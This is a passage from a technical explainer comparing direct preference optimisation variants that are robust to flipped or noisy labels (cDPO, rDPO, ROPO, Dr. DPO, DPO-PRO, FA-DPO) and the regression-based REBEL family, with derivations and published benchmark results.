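| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | no limit | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Rewards rise almost exactly in line with the target margins, and cDPO and IPO, which have nearly the same target, earn nearly the same reward. This suggests that cDPO did poorly because its target was too small. The flips had already cut the apparent preference from 100% to 60%, and cDPO's smoothing cut it further to 52%, which left almost no preference for the model to learn.

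The score also favoured the aggressive methods, because it measured only sentiment and did not penalise a model for moving far from the reference. If all five methods used the same β, a smaller β could have helped cDPO, IPO and DPO considerably.

Step size may have contributed too. At the start of training every margin is zero, so the gradients of DPO, cDPO and rDPO point in the same direction and differ only in scale. At ε = 0.4, the initial gradient weight is 0.1 for cDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 2.5 for rDPO. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and would remove much of the 25-fold difference between cDPO and rDPO, but plain gradient descent would not.

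The results are also less precise than two decimal places imply. DPO's reward fell to 0.72 at 400 steps, well below cDPO's 0.82, before it recovered. The reported standard deviations measure the spread across generated reviews, not across training runs, so they don't show how much the ranking depends on chance.

Smoothing did help in a companion test, in which Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the noisy pairs and then used PPO. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward-model loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the robust one. Perhaps smoothing kept the reward model from giving extreme scores to mislabelled reviews, while PPO could still move the language model far towards the outputs that scored best.

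Their other experiment used the HH dialogues without artificial flips. They tried rDPO with ε from 0.1 to 0.4, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, and used the same value for cDPO. The figures are each method's gain over the fine-tuned starting model in win rate against the dataset's chosen answers.

| Model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
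| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

This is better evidence that rDPO can help with naturally occurring errors, because nobody added them to fit its assumptions. The comparison with cDPO is weaker because Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε to suit rDPO, and cDPO might have done better with a smaller value.

The best value of ε, 0.1, is lower than the 18–30% error rates that audits of HH have suggested. Overestimating ε hurts rDPO badly, so a low value may work best even when the true error rate is higher.

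### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues compared the methods again on a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They flipped 10–30% of the labels, set the flip rate in cDPO and rDPO to its true value, and trained each model for two passes over the data with three random seeds. A reward model then compared each model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. A score of 50% means a method did as well as DPO without the added flips.

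| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

At every flip rate, rDPO did better than DPO and cDPO did worse, the same order as in the 2024 tests. rDPO recovered about 85% of the performance DPO lost at 10% flips, but only about 35% at 30%. A growing need for data would produce this pattern, because the dataset stayed the same size while, in theory, rDPO needs six times as many pairs at 30% flips as it does with clean labels.

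The flip rate Luo and colleagues supplied was probably also too low, because it covered only the flips they had added, not the errors already in UltraFeedback.

After one pass over the data, the three methods scored within about a point of each other. After the second, cDPO fell behind DPO, even though its finite target should help most when a model begins to memorise individual labels. This suggests that learning too little did more harm here than memorising did. The test used β = 0.01, so a gap of h = 100 gives a margin of only 1, and many pairs may never have come near cDPO's target.

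cDPO does better in *CompassDPO* (2026), which tests the methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, with up to 30% of the labels flipped. Performance declined more slowly with cDPO and rDPO than with DPO, but still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. cDPO's effect therefore seems to depend on the task, the metric and the settings. A model that has to refuse dangerous requests may benefit from caution that would not help it in a contest over the best answer.

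Some published comparisons may not test the method they name. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) attributes its formula for rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues, but the printed formula has a plus sign between the two terms and no denominator, which makes it the cDPO loss. The sign of the training loss is a quick check on any implementation, because the cDPO loss is never negative, whereas the true rDPO loss at ε = 0.1 drops below zero once the margin passes about 1.6.

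Conservative and robust DPO each apply the same correction to every pair, including those whose labels are obviously right. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead uses a flip probability that differs from pair to pair. When that probability exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and training favours the answer the annotator rejected.

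## What if the labelling errors are not random or their rate is unknown?

Conservative and robust DPO assume a single flip rate for all pairs, but real annotators are more reliable on some pairs than on others. Several newer methods therefore treat pairs differently, and most use the model's own predictions to decide how much to trust each label.

### Where errors gather

Annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* models this with a flip probability that falls as a pair gets further from the boundary between preferred and rejected answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates a similar pattern in labels that record which of two preference pairs has the clearer winner. The probability of a correct label is σ(d/τ), where d is the difference between the two pairs'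 reward gaps and τ controls the noise.

This kind of noise would do DPO little harm on ordinary preference pairs. If annotators choose the better answer with probability σ(Δr/τ) instead of σ(Δr), the labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with every reward difference divided by τ. Dividing β by τ restores the intended gap h on every pair.

Errors that depend on the annotator or the topic are harder to undo. An annotator without medical training might judge recipes well and health advice badly. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DARC* that annotators disagree for systematic reasons, not only because of random noise around one true score. If most labels on a topic are wrong, they look exactly like a real majority for the worse answer, so no correction based on the labels alone can recover the correct ones.

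A bias towards whichever answer comes first is less of a problem. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that different flip rates for the two positions are equivalent to one symmetric rate, because swapping the answers also swaps the label. This doesn't help with a bias that depends on the answers themselves, such as a preference for long ones.

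The damage from non-random flips also depends on the data. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, flips that depended on a pair's features behaved like random ones when the features had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. With skewed features and 40% of labels flipped, the exact noisy likelihood had an error of 0.85 for feature-dependent flips and 0.63 for random ones.

### One correction for two kinds of pair

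Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are easy and half are close. On the easy pairs, 85% of people prefer answer A and annotators make no labelling errors. On the close pairs, 65% prefer A and annotators flip 20% of the labels. The average flip rate is 10%, so a developer who estimates it correctly will set ε = 0.1.

| | Easy pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True preference for A | 85% | 65% |
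| Learned by DPO | 85% | 59% |
| Learned by cDPO | 78% | 57% |
| Learned by rDPO | 94% | 61% |

DPO is exactly right on the easy pairs, and both corrections introduce errors there. On the close pairs, rDPO undoes little more than a third of the error caused by flipped labels. The correction is too strong where the labels are clean and too weak where they are noisy, even though the average flip rate is right.

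### ROPO: less weight for contradicted labels

DPO gives the most gradient weight to pairs where the model's ranking is the opposite of the label, so once a model has learned most preferences correctly, mislabelled pairs get the largest weights.

ROPO (robust preference optimisation), the method of Liang and colleagues, reduces the weight of strongly contradicted pairs. Its loss is

4α/(1 + α)² · [L(z) + α·σ(−z)],

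where L(z) = −log σ(z) is the DPO loss and α is at least 1. The added term, σ(−z), never exceeds 1, so a single wrong label can raise it only so far. Its slope fades when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with the label. The table gives the resulting gradient weights for α = 14, the value in the main experiments.

| Margin z | DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
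| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Training then alternates with filtering:

1. Train the model on the current pairs with the ROPO loss.
2. Remove the pairs with the highest loss, 20% of them in the main experiments.
3. For each removed prompt, sample new answers from the model and pair each one with both original answers, marking the original as better. Add the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

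The theory assumes random flips at a rate below one half. The third step also assumes that both the preferred and the rejected original answers are better than anything the model now writes, which becomes less plausible as the model improves. ROPO does not need a flip rate, but its users must similarly guess what share of pairs to remove, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that removing a fixed share can discard too many pairs or too few.

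When 40% of the labels were flipped at random, ROPO had a win rate of 75.8% on TL;DR with Mistral-7B. The next best method, rDPO, had 52.6%. Liang and colleagues also tested ROPO's parts separately on UltraFeedback.

| Version | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
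| Loss, filter and new answers | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues describe the filter as the most effective part of ROPO, but with 40% of the labels flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and the filter added 1.7. Without added flips, the loss and filter together did slightly worse than DPO, and ROPO beat DPO only when the new answers were included. ROPO also beat DPO by 16 points on TL;DR without added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the data already contained noise, but the extra training pairs could explain part of the gain.

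### Dr. DPO and worst-case training

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO), which changes only how the losses of different pairs combine. Instead of averaging L(z), it minimises

−β′ log(average of e^(−L(z)/β′)).

The setting β′ is separate from β and defaults to 1. The formula multiplies each pair's usual DPO gradient by a factor that shrinks as the pair's loss grows. In a batch of two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the factors are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, and about 2 and nearly 0 at β′ = 0.1.

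Dr. DPO is closely related to ROPO. Since e^(−L(z)) = σ(z), its loss at β′ = 1 is −log(average of σ(z)). Minimising this loss over a whole dataset is the same as minimising the average of σ(−z), the term that ROPO adds to DPO.

The name is misleading, though, because distributionally robust optimisation normally trains a model for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one, which puts more weight on high-loss pairs. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes robust DPO in this way. In the two-pair batch, the worst-case version would swap the factors to 0.58 and 1.42. Wu and colleagues also call their objective a worst case, but their equation uses the best case, the distribution that maximises the log-likelihood, and this protects the model from flipped labels.

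The worst-case versions address a different problem, in which users or prompts change after training. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for shifts in the whole data distribution. It measures them by KL divergence or by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against shifts in prompts, and *TPO* (2026) guards against shifts in groups, prompts and preferences together. If many labels are flipped, giving extra weight to high-loss pairs could make the errors more harmful.

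Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH with a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and measured how often the chosen answer in held-out pairs had the higher implicit reward.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate throughout, but it lost 7.4 points between the first and last columns, almost as many as DPO's 8.4. Most of its advantage was already present without added flips. Dr. DPO's win rate with GPT-4 as judge rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. Adding label errors should not improve the answers, so either the win rate is noisy or the flips prevented some other kind of overfitting.

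A developer can use Dr. DPO without estimating a flip rate, but the best β′ fell as noise increased, so the choice of β′ still depends on the unknown rate.

### DPO-PRO: guarding against uncertain preferences

DPO-PRO applies worst-case training to the preferences alone and treats the prompts and answers as reliable. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, start from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer answer A. They allow the true probability p to be anywhere in the range

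(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

and minimise the loss for the worst p in it. At q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the range runs from 0.67 to 0.93. The worst p is the end of the range that goes against the model's current preference.

Let z be A's margin over the other answer. Because L(z) − L(−z) = −z, the loss simplifies to

qL(z) + (1 − q)L(−z) + c|z|.

The first two terms are the DPO loss for a soft preference. The third penalises confidence in either direction. Here c = √(ρq(1 − q)), and c is capped where p would otherwise leave the range from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0.1, the model learns an 80% preference as 67% and doesn't learn a 60% preference, because the penalty holds z at zero. The penalty disappears when q is 0 or 1.

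DPO-PRO's protection therefore depends on q. Querying an AI judge repeatedly measures its consistency rather than its accuracy. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, q is 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO offers no protection.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with the small model Phi-3 Mini, using a reward model to supply q. They mixed each preference with its reverse at a fixed rate and compared the results with the dataset's chosen answers.

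| Method | No mixing | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO was ahead only at 60%, where the data favoured the wrong answer in every pair. For example, a 90% preference for A had become 42%. A method that learns less from its data will do better in that case, and Dr. DPO, which strengthens majorities, did worst. At the more realistic 30%, the order was reversed.

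The public-health test used data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that runs a phone-based programme for mothers. Health workers could call 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. The language model turned an instruction, such as to prioritise young mothers with low incomes, into a reward function, which a planning algorithm used to choose whom to call. GPT-4o mini compared each pair of candidate functions ten times by their outcomes, which gave 9,500 pairs with soft preferences.

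Kim and colleagues scored the resulting call plans with human-designed reward functions. DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.3 scored 5,797, DPO 5,465 and Dr. DPO 5,480. After 30% mixing, DPO-PRO scored 5,905, DPO 5,707 and Dr. DPO 5,675. A larger Gemini model that revised its reward functions through repeated simulation reached 6,073 without fine-tuning, but cost much more per request.

All three fine-tuned methods improved when their labels got worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added noise discouraged overfitting to labels that were already unreliable. They found an even larger reversal in an earlier test with Llama 3 8B, where 30% mixing raised DPO-PRO's win rate from 35.3% to 63.9% and lowered DPO's from 55.0% to 45.0%. The public-health results are promising, but too erratic to show that DPO-PRO is reliably more robust.

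### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which uses the exact noisy likelihood as its loss but replaces the single flip rate ε with an estimate εₓ for each pair.

A logistic regression, the flip model, predicts εₓ from the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Its inputs are the average and the absolute difference of each feature across the two answers. Training starts with a warm-up for the flip model and then alternates between updating it and updating the language model. The proof that the flip model converges assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences, which is the method's goal.

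With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 66.6% for ROPO, 65.7% for cDPO, 65.0% for DPO and 64.0% for rDPO. But the researchers scored the pairs with another logistic model, built on the same kinds of features, and flipped every pair whose score passed a threshold. Although they gave FA-DPO only the length features to make the task harder, the errors still followed a pattern it could learn. Without added flips, Pythia-1B's win rate was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO, so this test provides no evidence that FA-DPO improves answers when the errors are natural.

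FA-DPO also can't represent an annotator who favours longer answers. Such an annotator makes mistakes when the better answer is shorter, but FA-DPO uses the absolute difference in length, which is the same whichever answer is better. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows for this by giving each pair two flip rates, one in each direction. Neither rate is known, so the method learns a weighting function and uses the theoretically best weights only as a guide to its shape.

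### Telling hard pairs from wrong ones

The loss is high when the model's preference differs from the label, whether the annotator made a mistake, the label reflects a minority view, or the model is wrong.

Every margin is zero at the start of training, so a pair develops an unusually high loss only when its label conflicts with what the model has learned from other pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which the more confident answer is better and 20 in which the confident answer is dangerously wrong. The labels on those 20 pairs may be correct and still have some of the highest losses. ROPO and Dr. DPO would then give little weight to the examples most needed to train the model.

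Even a perfect model could not identify mistakes with certainty. If it gives the recorded preference a true probability of p, the chance that the label is a flip is

ε(1 − p) / [p(1 − ε) + ε(1 − p)].

| True probability of the recorded preference | Chance of a flip at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 92% |

When the recorded preference has a 20% probability, more than two thirds of the labels still reflect what the annotator actually preferred. Flipped labels are easy to spot only where nearly everyone agrees.

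Liang and colleagues tested their filter on TL;DR with Llama-2-7B. Of the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, 60% had flipped labels, compared with about 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO loss. If 20% of all labels were flipped, removing that fifth would halve the flip rate among the remaining pairs to 10%, but would also discard a tenth of the correctly labelled pairs. Because the labels were flipped at random, some of the errors were in easy pairs, where mistakes stand out. Natural errors are concentrated in close pairs and should be harder to find.

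Luo and colleagues simulated mistakes on easy comparisons, such as careless clicks, to test how well methods detect flipped labels. PLC-DPO found nearly every flipped label, but 63–70% of the pairs it flagged had correct labels. Their own reliability-weighted DPO can reduce a pair's weight until training reverses the label. In a cautious configuration, it reversed 27–85% of the flipped labels, depending on the setting, and 98–99% of its reversals were right. But when they tuned the method for the best fit on validation data, it mostly reduced weights without reversing labels, because reversing even a few correct labels worsened the fit more than reversing a flipped label improved it.

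### Minority preferences

If every label is sincere and some share of people prefer answer A, the losses reach their minima at quite different preferences. DPO-PRO takes that share as q, and the figures for ROPO exclude its filter.

| Share preferring A | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 100% | 67% |
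| 95% | 95% | 99.6% | 100% | 88% |

ROPO and Dr. DPO turn a modest majority into near or complete certainty. This also makes them resistant to random flips, because flips at a rate below one half leave the majority in place. ROPO's filter amplifies the majority further, since the minority's labels have the highest losses once the model favours the majority. A larger β′ makes Dr. DPO less extreme, and at β′ = 2 it learns a 60% preference as 69%. DPO-PRO instead weakens the majority's lead.

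Liang and colleagues recognise part of this risk. For example, they say the filter might discard a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination because its label is wrong. Sampling new answers keeps the prompt in the dataset, but it doesn't restore a minority's opinion about the original two answers.

Zou and colleagues note that training methods designed to protect minority groups need data on which group each preference came from. Their method, DARC, leaves the model unchanged and chooses among several candidate answers when a user asks a question. It scores each candidate by a soft version of its worst rating. If four people all rate one answer 7 and rate another 10, 10, 10 and 1, the second has the higher average (7.75). At a sensitivity of 1, however, DARC scores the first 7 and the second about 2.4. Without several human ratings, DARC estimates disagreement from how much a reward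 model's scores vary under small perturbations.

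## What does REBEL gain by regressing on reward differences?

REBEL (regression to relative rewards) trains the model to reproduce the difference between two answers' numerical scores, whereas most of the losses so far start from a label that records which answer won. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *REBEL* as a simpler replacement for PPO. (Zhaolin Gao is not the Gao who studied preference noise.) Like PPO, REBEL is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes new answers as it trains and a reward function scores them.

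### From a reward to a target gap

The derivation matches DPO's until the last step. In each round of training, REBEL has the same goal as RLHF, except that π_t, the model at the start of the round, serves as the reference. The optimal model π is therefore π_t reweighted by e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward and subtracting the result for another answer y′ to the same prompt cancels the term with Z(x), as before, which leaves

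βh = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Here h is the log-ratio gap between y and y′, measured against π_t. DPO has no rewards to put on the right side, so it inserts βh into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the labels. REBEL does have rewards. Writing Δr for their difference, it minimises

(βh − Δr)²,

which is smallest at h = Δr/β. The order of the answers makes no difference, because swapping them changes the sign of both h and Δr. Two answers with equal scores have a target gap of zero, so near-ties need no special rule.

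If every chosen answer's reward is exactly ½ higher than the rejected one's (Δr = ½), the loss becomes (βh − ½)², which is the IPO loss multiplied by β². IPO is thus a single round of REBEL on a fixed dataset with these reward differences and the reference model as π_t. The table compares the targets at β = 0.1 and the gradient weight on each pair at the start of training.

| Reward difference | Target h, REBEL | Target h, IPO | Starting weight, REBEL | Starting weight, IPO | Starting weight, DPO |
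|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

Offset DPO also uses the size of the difference, but it keeps the logistic loss and so never reaches a finite target.

However, regressing on reward differences makes REBEL depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every reward doubles every target, as halving β would. Large errors in the scores also matter more, because a pair with a mistaken difference of 10 starts training with a hundred times the weight of a pair with a correct difference of 0.1.

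### The training loop

Each round of REBEL has four steps:

1. The current model writes an answer y to each prompt in a batch. A second answer y′ comes from a source μ, which can be the current model again or an existing dataset.
2. The reward function scores both answers.
3. Gradient descent reduces the squared error (βh − Δr)² over these pairs.
4. The updated model becomes the new π_t, and the next round begins.

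REBEL becomes a hybrid of online and offline training when y′ comes from a dataset. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the current model generated both answers, so all the results below are for the online form.

Because the reference moves, β limits the size of each round but not the total distance from the starting model. If every regression were exact, ten rounds at β = 1 would multiply the relative odds of an answer that is one point better by e^10, or about 22,000. For summarisation, Gao and colleagues therefore subtract a second penalty from the reward,

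γ log[π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)],

where π_0 is the starting model and γ = 0.05. With exact rounds, training then settles at π_0 reweighted by e^(r/γ), where r is the reward before the penalty. That is the ordinary RLHF optimum with γ in place of β. At β = 1, each round would close 5% of the remaining distance, so β sets the speed and γ sets the destination.

### Mirror descent and natural policy gradient

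The update that multiplies π_t by e^(r/β) is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that measures the length of each step with a distance suited to the problem, here the KL divergence between probability distributions. Gao and colleagues show that REBEL performs this update exactly if the regression has no error on any possible answer. The average reward then never falls from one round to the next, and the shortfall from the best model shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

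Natural policy gradient approximates the same step for a model with adjustable parameters. It limits how far the model's output probabilities move, whereas ordinary gradient descent limits how far the parameters move. Converting between these limits requires the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter and is impractical for a model with billions of them. Gao and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient is an approximate form of REBEL, obtained by replacing the log-probabilities with a linear approximation and solving the least-squares problem once. REBEL takes ordinary gradient steps on the original problem, so it doesn't need the matrix.

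PPO avoids the matrix with a cruder heuristic called clipping, which stops training on an answer once its probability has changed by more than a fixed ratio. Gao and colleagues object that clipping doesn't guarantee that the new model stays close to the old one, and that it wastes part of each batch. PPO also trains a critic, an extra network that predicts the expected reward, which brings the number of large models held in memory to four. REBEL needs no critic because each answer's reward serves as the baseline for the other. At the start of a round, the gradient for y is multiplied by r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

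REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simple policy-gradient method, uses almost the same baseline: it subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that the squared loss and RLOO are equivalent when the model writes fresh answers for every gradient step. REBEL's first step on a batch is therefore an RLOO step with two answers per prompt. The two methods differ when training continues on the same batch, as it did for four passes in the summarisation tests, because the term βh then shrinks the update from each pair as that pair approaches its target.

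### What the guarantee needs

No regression is exact on every possible answer, so Gao and colleagues also prove a result that tolerates errors. Let ε be an upper limit on the average squared error in each round, measured on new pairs from the same sources. Let π* be any model to compare with, and let C be the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and answers. After T rounds, at least one of the models earns an average reward that falls short of π*'s by no more than the order of

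√(1/T) + √(Cε).

This bound is small only if the regression generalises well in every round and μ gives reasonable probability to the answers π* would produce. At least one answer in each pair should also come from the current model. Otherwise the regression could be accurate on the training pairs but wrong about the answers the model now produces. The proof also assumes bounded reward estimates and a β suited to the number of rounds.

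C is the hardest term to keep small because it depends on the probabilities of whole answers. If π* favours one 300-token answer by just 0.1 log units per token more than μ does, C is at least e^30, or about 10¹³, and keeping √(Cε) below 0.1 requires ε to be about 10⁻¹⁵ or smaller. For a language model, the theorem is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than as a numerical guarantee.

The bound also measures success by the reward function used in training. If a reward model gives high scores to padded answers, a model that writes padded answers satisfies the bound.

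### Cyclic preferences

Rewards put all answers on one scale, so the ordinary form of REBEL cannot represent a cycle any better than DPO can. Gao and colleagues describe a version that uses a preference model instead, which estimates the probability p(y ≻ y′) that people prefer one answer to another. The current model writes a third answer y″, and the regression target becomes

[2p(y ≻ y″) − 1] − [2p(y′ ≻ y″) − 1].

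This averages, over many third answers, to twice the difference between the win rates of y and y′ against the current model. A difference in win rates also appears at the same point in IPO's derivation.

In the earlier cycle example, B made up 60% of the answers and A had the highest win rate. If the current model writes answers in those proportions, the next round makes A more common. Once A is common, C's score rises, because C always beats A. The model can therefore keep cycling without settling.

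For this reason the theorem concerns a mixture that picks a model at random from all the rounds. Under the theorem's conditions, the mixture is close to a Nash equilibrium, so no other model would beat it by much on average. Online IPO also aims for an equilibrium, but its game includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and this version of REBEL has no such penalty. The coverage condition is much stricter than before, because μ must cover the answers of every possible competitor. Gao and colleagues report no experiments with cyclic preferences, so the support for REBEL's handling of them is only theoretical.

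### Summaries and images

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A reward model the same size as the language model scored the summaries. GPT-4 then compared 600 of the models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
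| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

The most informative comparison is with iterative DPO, which used the same loop and reward model as REBEL but reduced each pair of scores to a label and applied the logistic loss. At 2.8 billion parameters, moving from a fixed dataset to the loop added 9.4 points, and regressing on the score differences added another 7.1.

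The second gain depends on tuning. REBEL scored 70.2% at β = 1, but 62.5% at β = 0.5 and 59.9% at β ≈ 1.4, both below iterative DPO. The KL divergence from the starting model was 29 at β = 1 and 17 at β = 0.5, although a lower β constrains the model less and should let it move further. Unstable training may explain part of the difference between these runs. Gao and colleagues list a single setting for iterative DPO, β = 0.05, so a more thorough search might have narrowed the gap.

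At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL was level with PPO and with RLOO using four answers per prompt. That version of RLOO scored 77.9%, while the two-answer version, REBEL's closest relative, scored 74.2%. The PPO and RLOO figures at this size come from other papers, so small differences mean little. REBEL's practical advantage is that it ran faster and used less memory than PPO and four-answer RLOO in measurements at 2.8 billion parameters.

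The image experiment needed no preference pairs. Gao and colleagues trained a fast image generator on prompts naming 45 common animals. The rewards came from a model that predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty from 1 to 10. The baseline was a simplified PPO with clipping but no critic. REBEL improved faster at first and ended at a similar score. Both methods made plain pictures of animals look more like artwork, because the reward model scores artwork highest.

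### The chat experiments

To test REBEL on general conversation, Gao and colleagues first used it to train OpenChat-3.5. They compared the result with Starling-7B, whose developers had trained the same base model with the same reward model but a different algorithm, APA. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions, REBEL scored 8.06 and APA scored 7.43. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL had the higher length-corrected win rate (17.3% to 14.7%), but APA had the higher uncorrected rate (14.2% to 12.8%).

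A test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct better isolates the effect of the scores. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. DPO and the first round of REBEL then trained on the same pairs.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 22.6% | 8.10 | 22.3 |
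| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 8.11 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 8.13 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 8.07 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 8.01 | 30.0 |

The paper's introduction gives other figures for its Llama-3-8B model, 30.1% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and 8.16 on MT-Bench. No row of the results matches them, so they may come from different runs.

On identical pairs, the scores added 3.4 points to the length-corrected win rate and almost nothing to the other three measures. Fresh answers seem to matter far more, since Gao and colleagues cite a length-corrected win rate of about 28% for DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 44.9% here. Choosing the best and worst of five answers also removes most near-ties, which probably leaves less for the scores to add. The later rounds improved results on AlpacaEval but lowered them on Arena-Hard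 and MT-Bench, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

This test used surprising settings, with β at 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 0.01 in the third, and γ at zero. At β = 10⁻⁶, a reward difference of 0.1 has a target gap of 100,000, and a gap of 1,000 contributes only 0.001 to βh. The loss therefore pushes each pair apart in proportion to its reward difference, and the push barely weakens as the gap grows. Any gain REBEL made over DPO in the first round came from giving clear wins more weight, because no pair could have come near its target.

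### Longer conversations and single answers

Two later methods from the same group keep the regression but change what the model regresses on. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) introduces REFUEL, a version for conversations with several turns. The current model conducts a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn, then writes two alternative replies. Each version of the conversation continues to its end, and the target is the difference between the two final scores, so it reflects how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. REFUEL also trains the model on conversations shaped by its own earlier replies, for which training on the final replies in recorded conversations would leave it unprepared.

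*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) removes the need for pairs. REBEL subtracts one answer's reward from another's only because β log Z(x) is unknown. With an estimate of that term, a single answer is enough, since the reward formula gives

β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The right side is the optimal advantage, and the new algorithm, A*-PO, regresses on an estimate of it. The paper reports that A*-PO matches or exceeds competing methods on reasoning benchmarks, with smaller KL divergences from the base model. In reasoning tasks a program can often check the final answer, so the reward need not come from preference labels, and the dataset faults that motivate most DPO variants don't arise.

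### Regression on a fixed dataset

A developer can also use reward differences without the loop. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train a reward model on the preference pairs, use it to score a fixed set of answers, and fit βh to the differences. This is one round of REBEL with a fixed reference. The regression pairs need no preference labels, so a developer can add as many as the reward model can score.

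Fisch and colleagues prove that this loss has the same optimum as RLHF if the dataset covers every possible answer. The reward model's scores are finite, so the target gaps stay finite even where DPO's would be infinite. They obtain IPO as a special case by giving the chosen answer a reward of 1 and the rejected one 0, which sets Δr to 1. The loss then matches IPO with IPO's β set to half the β used here.

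The pessimistic form allows for doubt about which reward model is right. It measures a language model's improvement over the reference with several plausible reward models and maximises the lowest result. Fisch and colleagues prove that, of the language models that are optimal for each reward model, the solution is the one closest to the reference. In practice, each training batch uses the reward model that the language model already fits best, and the loss gains a penalty proportional to KL(π_ref‖π). This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over answers that the reference would write, so it grows quickly if the trained model stops writing them, and it also discourages the fall in both answers' probabilities that a loss based only on h allows.

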